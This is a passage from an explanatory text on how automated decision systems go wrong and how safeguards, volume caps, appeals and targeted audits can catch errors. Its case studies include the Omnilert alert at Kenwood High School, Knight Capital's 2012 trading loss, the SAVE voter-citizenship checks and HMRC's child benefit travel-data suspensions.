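The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. The investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, whereas the company had cited the lighting on the chip bag and other problems with the image. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes racial bias played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have reported white students.

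The inspector general's reason does not rule out racial bias in the software. The face-search program in Britain's police database compares only facial features, yet it returned far more wrong candidates for Black women than for white people. Comparing false alerts for Black and white students, adjusted for how often each group appears on camera, would be a better test. Davis's question about the principal concerns a human decision, so no finding about the software can answer it.

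The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

### Which single change would have been enough

| Change | Would it have kept the police away? | Main drawback |
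|---|---|---|
| The cancellation replaces the alert at the same link | Very likely, if a page that is already open also updates | A mistaken cancellation could hide a real gun |
| The dispatcher checks the alert's status | Yes, if the caller mentions that the report comes from Omnilert | The check could delay help |
| Principals receive only validated alerts | Yes | Principals learn of a real gun a minute or two later |
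| Everyone uses the app | Only if it shows the alert's status beside the image | Staff must have the app open |
| More training | Perhaps | People forget rules they seldom need |
| A higher alert threshold | Probably not, if the score was 90% | The program misses more guns |

Replacing the alert would remove the need to notice a second message, but it would not update copies. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. A line on every alert telling people to check its status before calling the police would also appear in copies, although a worried reader might still ignore it.

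A status check protects against more mistakes, because it works regardless of what the principal saw or forwarded. It need not delay the response either. Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, so a dispatcher could have sent officers immediately and called the safety department while they drove. The officers would probably have learned on the way that three people had cancelled the alert.

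For a cancellation to work, the dispatcher has to know that there is an alert to check. The Kenwood officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which could equally have come from a witness. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, checking an alert's status before sending officers, and telling those officers when a call began with an AI alert. It also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception for new evidence, since a principal who sees a gun through the window should call the police without asking anyone first.

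Sending principals only validated alerts would be simpler, and it would not slow the official police response, because the safety department already waits for validation before it calls the police. But the principal would have a minute or two less to lock the doors, which could matter a great deal in a shooting. A status check during the drive is therefore the better choice.

None of the inspector general's recommendations would ensure that the dispatcher sees the cancellation. This is a serious gap because, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that schools lose control over alerts once police are involved.

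The recommendation to review the number of recipients has arithmetic on its side. If each of 15 people independently has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

With five recipients, the chance is about 10%. A benefit agency has the same problem if it sends copies of its flags to a housing office or a debt collector. When a reviewer cancels a flag, the agency needs a list of everyone who received it and confirmation that each of them has cancelled it too.

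### Choosing a milder or reversible action

The Kenwood officers could also have done less harm after they arrived. Officers who know that a call began with a cancelled software alert could watch from a distance first, or have one officer talk to the students. Officers who expect a gun do have reason to protect themselves, and the county police supported the Kenwood officers' actions, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator.

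Police detained Allen, and nobody can undo that. Davis said the following month that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

Srivastava and Sah expect automation to add more risk where failures are irreversible, as with surgical robots, than where someone can correct them later, as with content recommendations. Timing also affects whether an action can be reversed. If the cleaner's rent is due on the 1st and the agency withholds her payment on the 25th, it has about six days to correct the mistake before she falls behind. If it withholds the payment on the 2nd, it has almost a month.

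If the agency cannot be that quick, it can pay part of the benefit during a dispute, or pay all of it and recover the money from people who turn out to be ineligible. Recovery works poorly when the sum is large and the recipient is likely to disappear.

Mild actions carry a risk because staff may use them more freely. Suppose the agency stops suspending people and instead halves the payments of everyone the classifier flags, without review or notice. Then 2,940 eligible people lose half their benefit. Their total loss equals that of 1,470 full suspensions, two and a half times the loss under the old procedure. A mild action can also be too weak for the danger. For example, a warning on a doctor's screen may not stop a lethal prescription.

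### What a cap on volume is for

Some errors, such as Knight Capital's trading error on August 1, 2012, repeat too quickly for anyone to ask, wait or cancel. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how that error happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the counter that stopped this function once a customer's order was complete. When the market opened, customers' orders activated the function, and without the counter it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

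Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw unwanted positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

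Knight Capital (2012) announced a loss of about $440 million the next day. It later reported $461.1 million including related costs, which explains the SEC's figure of more than $460 million. The firm also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but exceeding it did not stop the software from sending orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. If these positions had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

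Automatically stopping trading when positions reached $2 million would have cut Knight's loss to roughly $130,000, if losses had stayed in proportion to the size of the positions. Srivastava and Sah suggest a switch that halts trading within five minutes. Knight would still have lost about $49 million with that switch, if losses had grown evenly over time. The automatic stop does better because nobody has to notice or understand the problem before it takes effect.

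The SEC also points to the lack of a check comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. Such a check is more reliable than a fixed cap on a busy day, when the cap might stop legitimate trades. Millions of outgoing orders for 212 incoming ones would indicate an error at any trading volume.

The benefit agency's 2,188 suspensions a year come to about nine per working day. If one employer's missing reports cause 200 wrongful suspensions on the same morning, a cap of 20 a day lets 20 through and holds the other 180. Someone must then find out why there are so many. If the software just resumes the next day, it will suspend all 200 people within two working weeks. A separate cap of five per employer would catch the problem sooner and show the investigator which employer to look at.

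A cap does not catch errors that arrive slowly. The agency's 588 wrongful suspensions, spread over a year, would never reach 20 a day. Caps are also unsuitable where a surge is likely to be real, as with ambulance calls after an earthquake, or where stopping is dangerous, as it is for a driverless car in the middle of a motorway.

### Why appeals are a weak safeguard

An appeal usually begins after the harm has, and only if the person affected starts it. The largest recent set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide US federal health coverage, mostly to older people. Insurers require approval in advance for many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports these results from the health policy organisation's analysis of government data:

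| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Requests that insurers decided | 52.8 million |
| Requests they denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials that led to an appeal | 11.5% |
| Appeals that overturned the denial in full or in part | 80.7% |

The figures combine decisions by people with decisions that involved software. They imply about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded, so appeals changed only about 9% of all denials. In an analysis of 2022 data, KFF suggested that patients might not know about the appeals process or find it intimidating, according to Healthcare Dive.

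It is tempting to conclude that insurers wrongly denied 80.7% of the 4.1 million requests, or 3.3 million. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Patients with strong cases, or with doctors who have time for the paperwork, are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the overturn rate too high for the rest. The bias could also go the other way if the sickest patients are too ill to appeal. The appeal figures alone leave almost every answer open:

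| If this share of the unappealed denials would also have failed on appeal | Share of all denials that would have failed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7% | 81% |
| 100% | 98% |

A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked required documents. A denial can therefore be reasonable when the insurer makes it and still be overturned once the doctor sends the missing documents.

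Differences between insurers are another reason not to apply one rate everywhere. Appeals overturned 51.0% of the contested denials at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser had the lowest rate even though its patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, which would be surprising if rare appeals were always the strongest ones. Kaiser is unusual in running its own hospitals, so the comparison doesn't prove much, but it does suggest that we shouldn't assume the bias always goes in one direction.

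An insurer could estimate the share of unappealed denials that would be overturned by sending a random sample of them to the staff who decide appeals. A sample of 400 would give that share to within about five percentage points. The staff would have to request any missing documents, as they would in a real appeal.

If the benefit agency's wrongly suspended claimants appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients, only about 55 of the 588 would get their benefit back. The agency could raise that number by putting a one-step appeal in the suspension notice and by having someone other than the original reviewer phone the employer. It could also keep paying until it decides the appeal, which would remove most of the harm for people who appeal in time. Ineligible claimants would then have a reason to appeal as well, so the agency would need to decide appeals quickly.

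Reversing a denial quickly matters even when an appeal is certain to succeed. KFF warns that delays from appeals may harm patients' health, and a later approval cannot always undo that harm. A second doctor should check any denial of urgent treatment before it takes effect.

A successful appeal can also help people who never appealed. If the cleaner proves that her employer failed to report her departure, the agency can look up everyone else it suspended because of that employer's records and restore their payments without waiting to hear from them.

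## How a few caught errors can reveal a mishandled category

An agency can't find everyone harmed by one employer's records until it realises that the employer is the cause. It usually starts with only a handful of corrected mistakes and an overall error rate that looks reassuring. The mistakes may be random, but they may also come from a systematic error, which recurs whenever a case has a certain feature. If so, a few of them can lead the agency to hundreds more.

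### How a low average hides a high error rate

In an invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and its software drops everything after a hyphen in a surname. One person in 200 has a hyphenated surname. For 60% of these people, the shortened name leads to someone else's record and a wrong decision. The software gets 0.1% of the other cases wrong.

| | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
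|---|---|---|---|
| People with hyphenated surnames | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | about 100 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100,000 | about 400 | 0.4% |

The overall error rate is an average in which each category counts in proportion to its size:

overall error rate = 0.005 × 0.60 + 0.995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004

The 0.4% figure overstates the risk fourfold for most people and understates it by a factor of 150 for people with hyphenated surnames. The overall error rate can also change while the software treats hyphenated surnames exactly as before. If the agency halves the error rate for everyone else, the overall rate falls to 0.35%. Without that improvement, the same software would have an overall rate of 0.7% in a region where 1% of people have hyphenated surnames.

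The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose camera software is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Both can be true if, for example, one passenger in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and the software misses every one.

The chapter contrasts such failures with those of steel axles, which break largely independently of one another. Software that shortens a name today will shorten it again tomorrow, and different models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Waymo's cars had recurring trouble with school buses, as the British child benefit checks did with travellers from Northern Ireland. An error made by a fixed rule is therefore a stronger reason to look for similar errors than a name misread by a tired clerk, who will probably read the next one correctly.

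### What a random audit can find

Suppose an auditor draws 500 of the agency's decisions at random and establishes the right answer for each. On average the sample contains two errors, 1.5 of them from people with hyphenated surnames and 0.5 from everyone else. Errors involving hyphenated surnames make up 0.3% of all decisions, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

An auditor who only counts the errors may report a rate of 0.4%, and the agency may do nothing because its target was 1%. If the auditor also reads the files, they may notice the hyphens and pull another 20 files that have one. These should contain about 12 errors. If hyphens made no difference, 20 files would contain 0.02 errors on average, and only about one such sample in 5,000 would contain two or more. Checking the extra files might take two days.

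If an audit finds no errors in a random sample of n cases, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". It works because if the true rate were 3 ÷ n, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. For 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%.

But that limit applies only to the overall rate. A random sample of 500 contains two or three people with hyphenated surnames on average, and has an 8% chance of containing none. The auditor needs to check 60 of these people's files and find no errors to conclude that the error rate for the group is below 5%. A random audit would have to cover about 12,000 decisions to include that many, so drawing 60 files directly from the group takes much less work.

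### From one error to its category

Tracing an error to its category takes four steps:

1. Find the feature of the case that caused the error, by working backwards through the failure chain.
2. Predict which other cases share the feature, and write the prediction down.
3. Draw a random sample of those cases and establish the right answer for each.
4. If the sample contains far fewer errors than predicted, redraw the category and test it again.

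The auditor's first guess about which category is mishandled is often wrong. Both errors in the audit may have involved women who had recently married, so the auditor might suspect that the software mishandles changes of name. If the real problem is hyphenated surnames, and one recently married woman in ten has one, 20 of these women's files will contain only about one error. That is fewer than expected if name changes were the problem, but more than the background rate would produce, and the surname in the file with the error is hyphenated. The auditor can then test hyphenated surnames, including those of people who never married.

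Which cases the auditor should sample also depends on what the agency is deciding. To cancel wrong flags, the agency needs the precision within the category, which the auditor can estimate from flagged people alone. To decide whether to exempt the whole category, it needs the false positive rate, so the auditor has to include people the software did not flag.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Any two cases have something in common. If an analyst compares two errors on 20 irrelevant features, and two random cases match on each feature 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that the errors match on at least one. The analyst may then mistake a coincidence for a mishandled category, such as people born in March.

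Larger samples do not remove the problem if the analyst tries enough categories. Statisticians often call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. An analyst who tests 100 harmless categories by that standard will find about five that look bad.

Testing new cases is the best protection against chance patterns, which usually won't reappear in them. At a background error rate of 0.1%, an analyst who tests 20 new files in each of 50 harmless categories can still expect one of those samples to contain an error. Two errors in the same sample would be much harder to attribute to chance. A known cause also makes a pattern more credible, so a pattern involving hyphens, which can send software to the wrong record, is more credible than one involving March, which has no known explanation.

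### Why SAVE flagged citizens as noncitizens

In 2025 the US government gave states a new way to check the citizenship of people on their voter rolls, by expanding the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program. States and agencies had mostly used SAVE to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. After an order from President Trump, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security data and let states search for many voters at once, for free. In an investigation with ProPublica, The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes an official saying that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

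By February 2026, at least seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported their results from SAVE. It had flagged about 4,200 people, or roughly 0.01%, as noncitizens. Even if every flag had been wrong, the errors would have affected only about one voter in 8,000.

The errors mainly affected citizens born abroad. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and their Social Security record may still list them as noncitizens after they naturalise. SAVE checks this record first. If it lists the person as a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases but cannot always find the person there. DHS's own immigration files hold some of the most accurate information, but searching them requires an identification number that states do not collect when people register to vote.

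Brianna Lennon, who runs elections in Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 flagged voters in November 2025. The second person's registration form had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony.

This one case was already strong evidence, though it could have been a fluke. The chance of finding a citizen among the first two names would have been 2% if 99% of SAVE's flags had been right, and 75% if only half had been. Lennon also knew the right answer for certain, and the form suggested the cause. Other Missouri clerks then recognised neighbours, colleagues and people they had registered at such ceremonies.

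If outdated records were the cause, newer records should clear many of the flags. In January 2026 Missouri sent its counties revised lists, which shrank from 74 names to 33 in Boone County and from 691 to 133 in St. Louis County. The state did not say what prompted the revision. But a federal official had told Missouri that one voter's result changed from noncitizen to citizen after DHS gained access to passport data, which is often more up to date.

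Officials could have predicted the problem. In 2019 Texas used driver's licence records to flag 95,000 registered voters as possible noncitizens, and many turned out to be naturalised citizens. Licences last for several years, and people who naturalise do not have to tell the licence agency (Texas Tribune, 2019). SAVE replaced these records with others that also lagged behind naturalisation. *The 'SAVE' Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens* (Swift and Huang, 2025) called for more testing before anyone applied the tool to state voter rolls.

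Such a test could have been small, provided it sampled flags rather than voters. By September 2026 Texas had found that about 22% of its flags were wrong. At that rate, a random check of 20 flags would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one citizen. A random check of 500 Texas voters would have had less than a 2% chance of including anyone whom SAVE had wrongly flagged.

### Redrawing the category

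"Naturalised citizens" is a useful first description of the people SAVE mishandled, but it is too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because SAVE evidently recognises many naturalised citizens. The Texas Tribune's *Texas secretary of state refers 33 potential noncitizen voters for criminal investigation* (2025) reports that federal data helped the state confirm that dozens of voters had naturalised.

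It is too narrow because some citizens born abroad never go through naturalisation themselves. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised, but SAVE flagged him. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* notes that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, warns in its fact sheet that the tool may be unable to confirm citizenship acquired in this way.

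A better description of the category is citizens whom Social Security still lists as noncitizens and whom DHS cannot find in its other databases. SAVE will flag nearly everyone in that category, although its error rate for all citizens born abroad may be low. DHS acknowledges that misspelt names and transposed digits can also cause wrong results, so some errors will fall outside this category.

Travis County in Texas had to revise a different prediction. The state's Department of Public Safety (DPS) issues driver's licences and also registers voters. It should ask those who register for proof of citizenship, and it keeps copies. Of the county's 97 flagged voters, 26 had registered there, so their proof should have been on file. The Fulcrum's *Texas flagged some voters as ‘potential noncitizens’*, a republished article by the election newsroom Votebeat, reports what the state found when it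 looked:

| Flagged voters in Travis County | Number | Proof of citizenship on file at DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Registered at DPS | 26 | 8 |
| Registered elsewhere | 71 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 11 |

Registering at DPS was therefore a much less reliable predictor of proof of citizenship than the county had reason to expect. A search limited to DPS registrations would have missed three of the 11 people the records cleared, because those three had registered elsewhere. The 18 people who registered at DPS but were not cleared may have naturalised since they showed their documents, or DPS may have registered them by mistake. The Washington Times (2026) attributes a much higher figure to the county, 65 cleared out of 97. Later checks might explain some of the difference, but the two counts are hard to reconcile.

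### Why 12 of 84 and 12 of 26 are both misleading

In Denton County, north of Dallas, SAVE flagged 84 voters. The Texas Tribune gives this breakdown:

- 12 proved that they were citizens.
- 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and county staff had registered them by mistake. None had voted.
- 58 did not reply to the county's letter, or the post office returned it. The county cancelled their registrations.

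Twelve of 84 is 14%, but this is a minimum because it treats all 58 people who did not reply as noncitizens. At least one of them, Nel of Denton County, was a citizen. He had a US passport but did not want to send a copy and had not yet taken it to the county office, so the county cancelled his registration.

Of the 26 cases the county had settled, 12 (46%) were citizens, but those 26 are not a random sample of the 84. The county could identify the 14 noncitizens from its own files, while a citizen's case was settled only after the person opened the letter, found the right document and sent it in. Noncitizens whom the county couldn't identify from its files had little reason to reply.

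| Assumption about the 58 who did not reply | Citizens among the 84 | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None are citizens | 12 | 14% |
| The same share are citizens as in the settled cases | about 39 | 46% |
| All are citizens | 70 | 83% |

NPR counted 14 proven citizens instead of 12, which would raise the minimum to 17% and the share of settled cases to 50%. Either way, the county's figures only place the true share somewhere between about one flag in seven and five in six.

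### What Missouri and Texas did with the flags

The two states received the same kind of flag but acted on it at different points:

| | Missouri | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Voters checked | About 6,000 whom the state already had reason to doubt | The whole roll of more than 18 million |
| Flags | More than 1,200 in seven of the ten largest counties | 2,724 |
| First action | The state told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote | The state told counties to investigate, and most sent letters |
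| If the voter did nothing | The voter stayed suspended until the state corrected the list | The county cancelled the registration after 30 days |
| Main correction | Revised lists in January 2026 | A check of licence records in May and June 2026 |

Missouri's order of events was worse for people who would have answered a letter, because they lost their vote before anyone asked them. On its lawyer's advice, the election board in the city of St. Louis did not follow the instruction and left its flagged voters alone. Missouri's later correction had an advantage, though, because voters cleared by the new lists got their status back without having to prove anything.

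Texas gave people a chance to object first, but it canceled the registrations of those who didn't reply. Many people had reasons for not replying. An election official in Cameron County told Votebeat about a citizen who was afraid to bring documents to a county building because federal officers might be there. NPR cites a survey in which 7% of adult citizens in Texas had no easy access to proof of citizenship.

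Checking licence records first would have kept hundreds of people from getting the letter. According to NPR, Texas had agreed with USCIS to do further checks when SAVE could not confirm someone's citizenship, and to contact the voter only if those failed. Yet the state sent the list to counties in October 2025 without checking it against DPS records. The Texas Tribune reports that the state asked DPS on May 4, 2026 to check all 2,724 people, and that DPS finished on June 16. The state then told counties to reinstate the citizens whose registrations they had cancelled.

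The check took about six weeks, but it came more than six months after the list went out. If the state had checked the list before sending it out, noncitizens would have stayed on the roll about six weeks longer. Texas could have limited that risk by first checking people who had voted recently.

### How officials defended the tool

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, told The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that the tool could not always find the latest information on people born abroad. He said states had to decide what to do when it could not confirm someone's citizenship. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that "no system is 100% accurate". When reporters asked whether it was a problem to suspend voters before checking the flags, he called it a "good point".

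Texas's secretary of state, Jane Nelson, said she had told counties to treat SAVE's results as weak matches so that they would investigate. This was sensible, but many counties had no access to the records they needed, and their investigation consisted of a letter. Nelson later had doubts about the data herself. In an April 2026 letter described by The Texas Tribune (2026), she praised SAVE but asked USCIS to tell her office if it found that anyone it had listed as a noncitizen was a citizen.

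Another supporter, Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy" with a 98% accuracy rate. By one measure SAVE did far better, since the wrong flags Texas has confirmed amount to about 0.003% of its registered voters. But a county clerk with a flagged voter's file needs to know how many of the flags are wrong, and neither figure measures that.

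SAVE also correctly flagged some noncitizens, including the 14 in Denton County. In Maricopa County, Arizona, it flagged 137 people, 60 of whom had voted. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that the county attorney investigated those 60 and found 52 citizens and 8 noncitizens. So 87% of those 60 flags were wrong, but the rate may not hold for the other 77 people. Noncitizens rarely vote, so flagged people who have voted are probably more likely to be citizens than those who haven't.

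### What Texas and the courts had decided by late 2026

In September 2026 Texas announced the results of its investigation. The state had confirmed nearly 600 of the flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 other people for investigation, according to *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026). *Federal charges announced in Texas are part of broader Trump focus* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that seven people face charges of voting illegally or falsely claiming citizenship.

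About 2,000 of the 2,724 people are in neither group. In response to the announcement, Declare lowered the Texas figure in its tracker of noncitizen voting and registration from 2,724 to 117. The new figure is a reasonable count of possible noncitizen voters, but it leaves out noncitizens who registered and never voted. The 2,000 may include many of them, as well as citizens who never replied and whose documents DPS does not have.

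In June of that year, a federal judge blocked the new version of SAVE, and another judge soon restored access for four states. In September the Supreme Court let states resume using it for the time being (Swenson, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*). According to Declare, states could check only individual voters until after the November elections, because federal law does not allow bulk checks so close to an election.

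In December the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE. It found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Stella's *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* reports that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that the centre thinks the true share of wrong flags is "likely higher". SAVE therefore wrongly flagged at least one in about 25,000 of the voters it checked. The centre still considers SAVE useful for confirming citizenship, but says officials should vet its noncitizen results carefully using other information.

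### When a few errors prove little

Lennon's discovery was unusually clear. Errors found through complaints are harder to interpret, because people choose whether to complain. If 12 of an agency's 15 complaints come from one town, its software may be mishandling something about that town, or a local advice centre may be good at helping people write letters. Complaints also tend to reveal only one kind of error, since someone who wrongly keeps a benefit has no reason to complain. The Missouri clerks' discoveries had a similar bias, because a clerk who has attended naturalisation ceremonies will recognise new citizens on a list more easily than noncitizens. A complaint is still a good starting point for a prediction, as long as the agency tests the prediction on cases that nobody complained about.

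Small groups can also produce striking results by chance. In Duval County, Texas, SAVE flagged three voters, and all three were citizens. But Texas sent lists to 177 counties. If a fifth of flags were wrong and every county had three, we would expect one or two counties to have only wrong flags by chance (177 × 0.2³ ≈ 1.4). Duval County's result is good evidence that SAVE makes mistakes, but not that it does worse there than elsewhere.

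Some decisions have no certain right answer. Suppose an agency decides who is fit for work, and two doctors who examine the same person disagree 30% of the time. A second doctor will then seem to find about six errors in any 20 files, even if the software handles the category correctly. The agency should mix in 20 files from other categories, without telling the doctor which are which, and compare how many errors the doctor finds in each group.

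Even citizenship is easier to confirm than to rule out. A US passport in a licence file is strong evidence that someone is a citizen, but a green card shows only that the person was not a citizen on the day they presented it. A check of licence records can therefore clear some people, but it cannot confirm that the rest are noncitizens.

Failing to answer a letter is weak evidence that someone is a noncitizen. Before the 2024 election, Texas governor Greg Abbott announced that the state had removed 6,500 noncitizens from its voter rolls. The Texas Tribune reports that the state had removed only 581 of those people as noncitizens, and that the others had not answered a letter.

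As with unappealed denials, a random sample can help estimate how many of the people who did not reply are citizens. Denton County could pick 20 of its 58 non-responders at random, search passport and licence records, and telephone or visit anyone whose citizenship the records did not confirm. If 10 turned out to be citizens, the best estimate for all 58 would be about 29. Cameron County sent more letters, which may reach people who overlooked the first one. Someone who is afraid to enter a county building may not answer a second letter either, but a records check can clear that person without a reply.

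## Comparing fixes by cost: the British child benefit checks

Texas had several ways to keep more citizens registered, each at a different price. An organisation with several possible fixes can compare them by asking the same questions about each:

- How many wrongful actions would it prevent?
- How much money and staff time would it take?
- How soon could it start?
- How many correct actions would it stop or delay?
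- Who has the authority to make the change?
- Will it last?

Part of the comparison fits into one formula:

cost per wrongful action prevented = (cost of the change + cost of correct actions lost or delayed) ÷ wrongful actions prevented

At the benefit agency in the running example, two more weeks of notice cost about $3,265 for each wrongful suspension prevented. If the reviewers instead phoned the employer about every flagged claim, at ten minutes a call and $40 an hour, the 4,540 calls would cost about $30,000. If they then cancelled 80% of wrong flags instead of 50%, wrongful suspensions would fall from 588 to 235, at a cost of about $86 for each one prevented.

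The cost of preventing each suspension depends on what the agency has already changed, because the chain formula multiplies the stages. Once reviewers phone every employer, a longer notice period can help only the remaining 235 people. If a third of them use it to find proof, it prevents 78 suspensions, compared with 196 without the calls, and the cost per suspension prevented rises to about $8,200.

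The formula leaves out speed, authority and durability. If a change would prevent 350 wrongful suspensions a year, each month of delay means about 29 more. A change that needs another organisation's consent can take much longer than one the agency can order itself. A change that makes someone's work harder may be reversed, as when British police chiefs raised the face-search threshold and then lowered it again.

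Organisations seldom publish enough to answer these questions. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, is an exception. It pays child benefit, and between 2024 and 2026 it changed every stage of its check for parents who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, then examined the results in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

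### What the pilot found

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which in 2026–27 is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Parents generally have to live in the UK to qualify. But HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so parents who emigrate can keep receiving the benefit for years.

To find them, HMRC turned to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which receives passengers' details from airlines before they fly. These details show who intended to travel but not who boarded, and the UK collects no border data on people leaving. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not to settle where someone lived.

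In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They dropped 527 cases, or 13%, because the person was evidently still working in the UK.

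HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But even with the PAYE check in place, HMRC had stopped the payments of 1,411 eligible families, 39% of all suspensions.

### How HMRC lost a safeguard between the pilot and the rollout

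HMRC planned to expand the checks with staff experienced in investigating tax credits, but their arrival was delayed, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check takes some judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension.

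In the transcript of his evidence to the Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, described this as streamlining. The committee's chair said she was puzzled about what the move was meant to achieve. A check at the end could restore someone's benefit but could not prevent the suspension. The cancellation of the alert at Kenwood High School had a similar weakness, because it did not reach the people who acted.

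The workshop also approved a 14-page letter with 73 questions, which HMRC sent to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). These travellers were probably the majority of claimants in the rollout, but HMRC needed the extra answers only from those who might keep their benefit abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

In another change, this one accidental, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A family could lose its benefit because of an old holiday. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Tesco employee, Simon Pilbrow, who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023. Two years later HMRC stopped his payments because it had no record of his return, although he had flown both ways through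 Heathrow. A 12-month search would not have included the trip, and a PAYE check would probably have cleared him.

No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risks of these changes. HMRC's own auditors found both problems in December 2025, after the harm had occurred.

### Who lost their payments

The rollout began in August 2025, and by the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people. The National Audit Office gives the results as of April 2026:

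| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Confirmed as eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by a later PAYE check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

HMRC had therefore wrongly suspended payments to 14,156 people, or 59%. A National Audit Office press release mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out those cleared through PAYE. In a September letter to the committee, Marks (2026) gave slightly later figures of about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 ineligible, with 100 cases still open.

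HMRC says that staff, not software, made each suspension by hand, following guidance, and that staff also assessed the evidence claimants sent in. So a person made each of the 14,156 wrongful suspensions. Before suspending anyone, HMRC removed 2,077 matches for reasons such as a death, another open enquiry or a government posting abroad. But without the PAYE records, staff had little evidence of whether an ordinary traveller had come home.

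The count of 14,156 could be too high because in October HMRC began to accept a phone call as proof of eligibility, which Marks called "a very high-trust model". Some parents who had emigrated may have kept their benefit by phoning, and HMRC thinks the calls explain why it found a smaller share of ineligible people than in the pilot.

The count could also be too low, because HMRC ended the benefit of people who never replied. In January 2026 Marks told MPs that 5,600 people had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. The number classed as ineligible then rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Not replying is better evidence of ineligibility here than in a check of voter rolls, since parents who still live in the UK have good reason to object when their money stops. But a family that had moved house might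 have missed the letter, and by July HMRC had reversed about 300 of these decisions.

### The PAYE check

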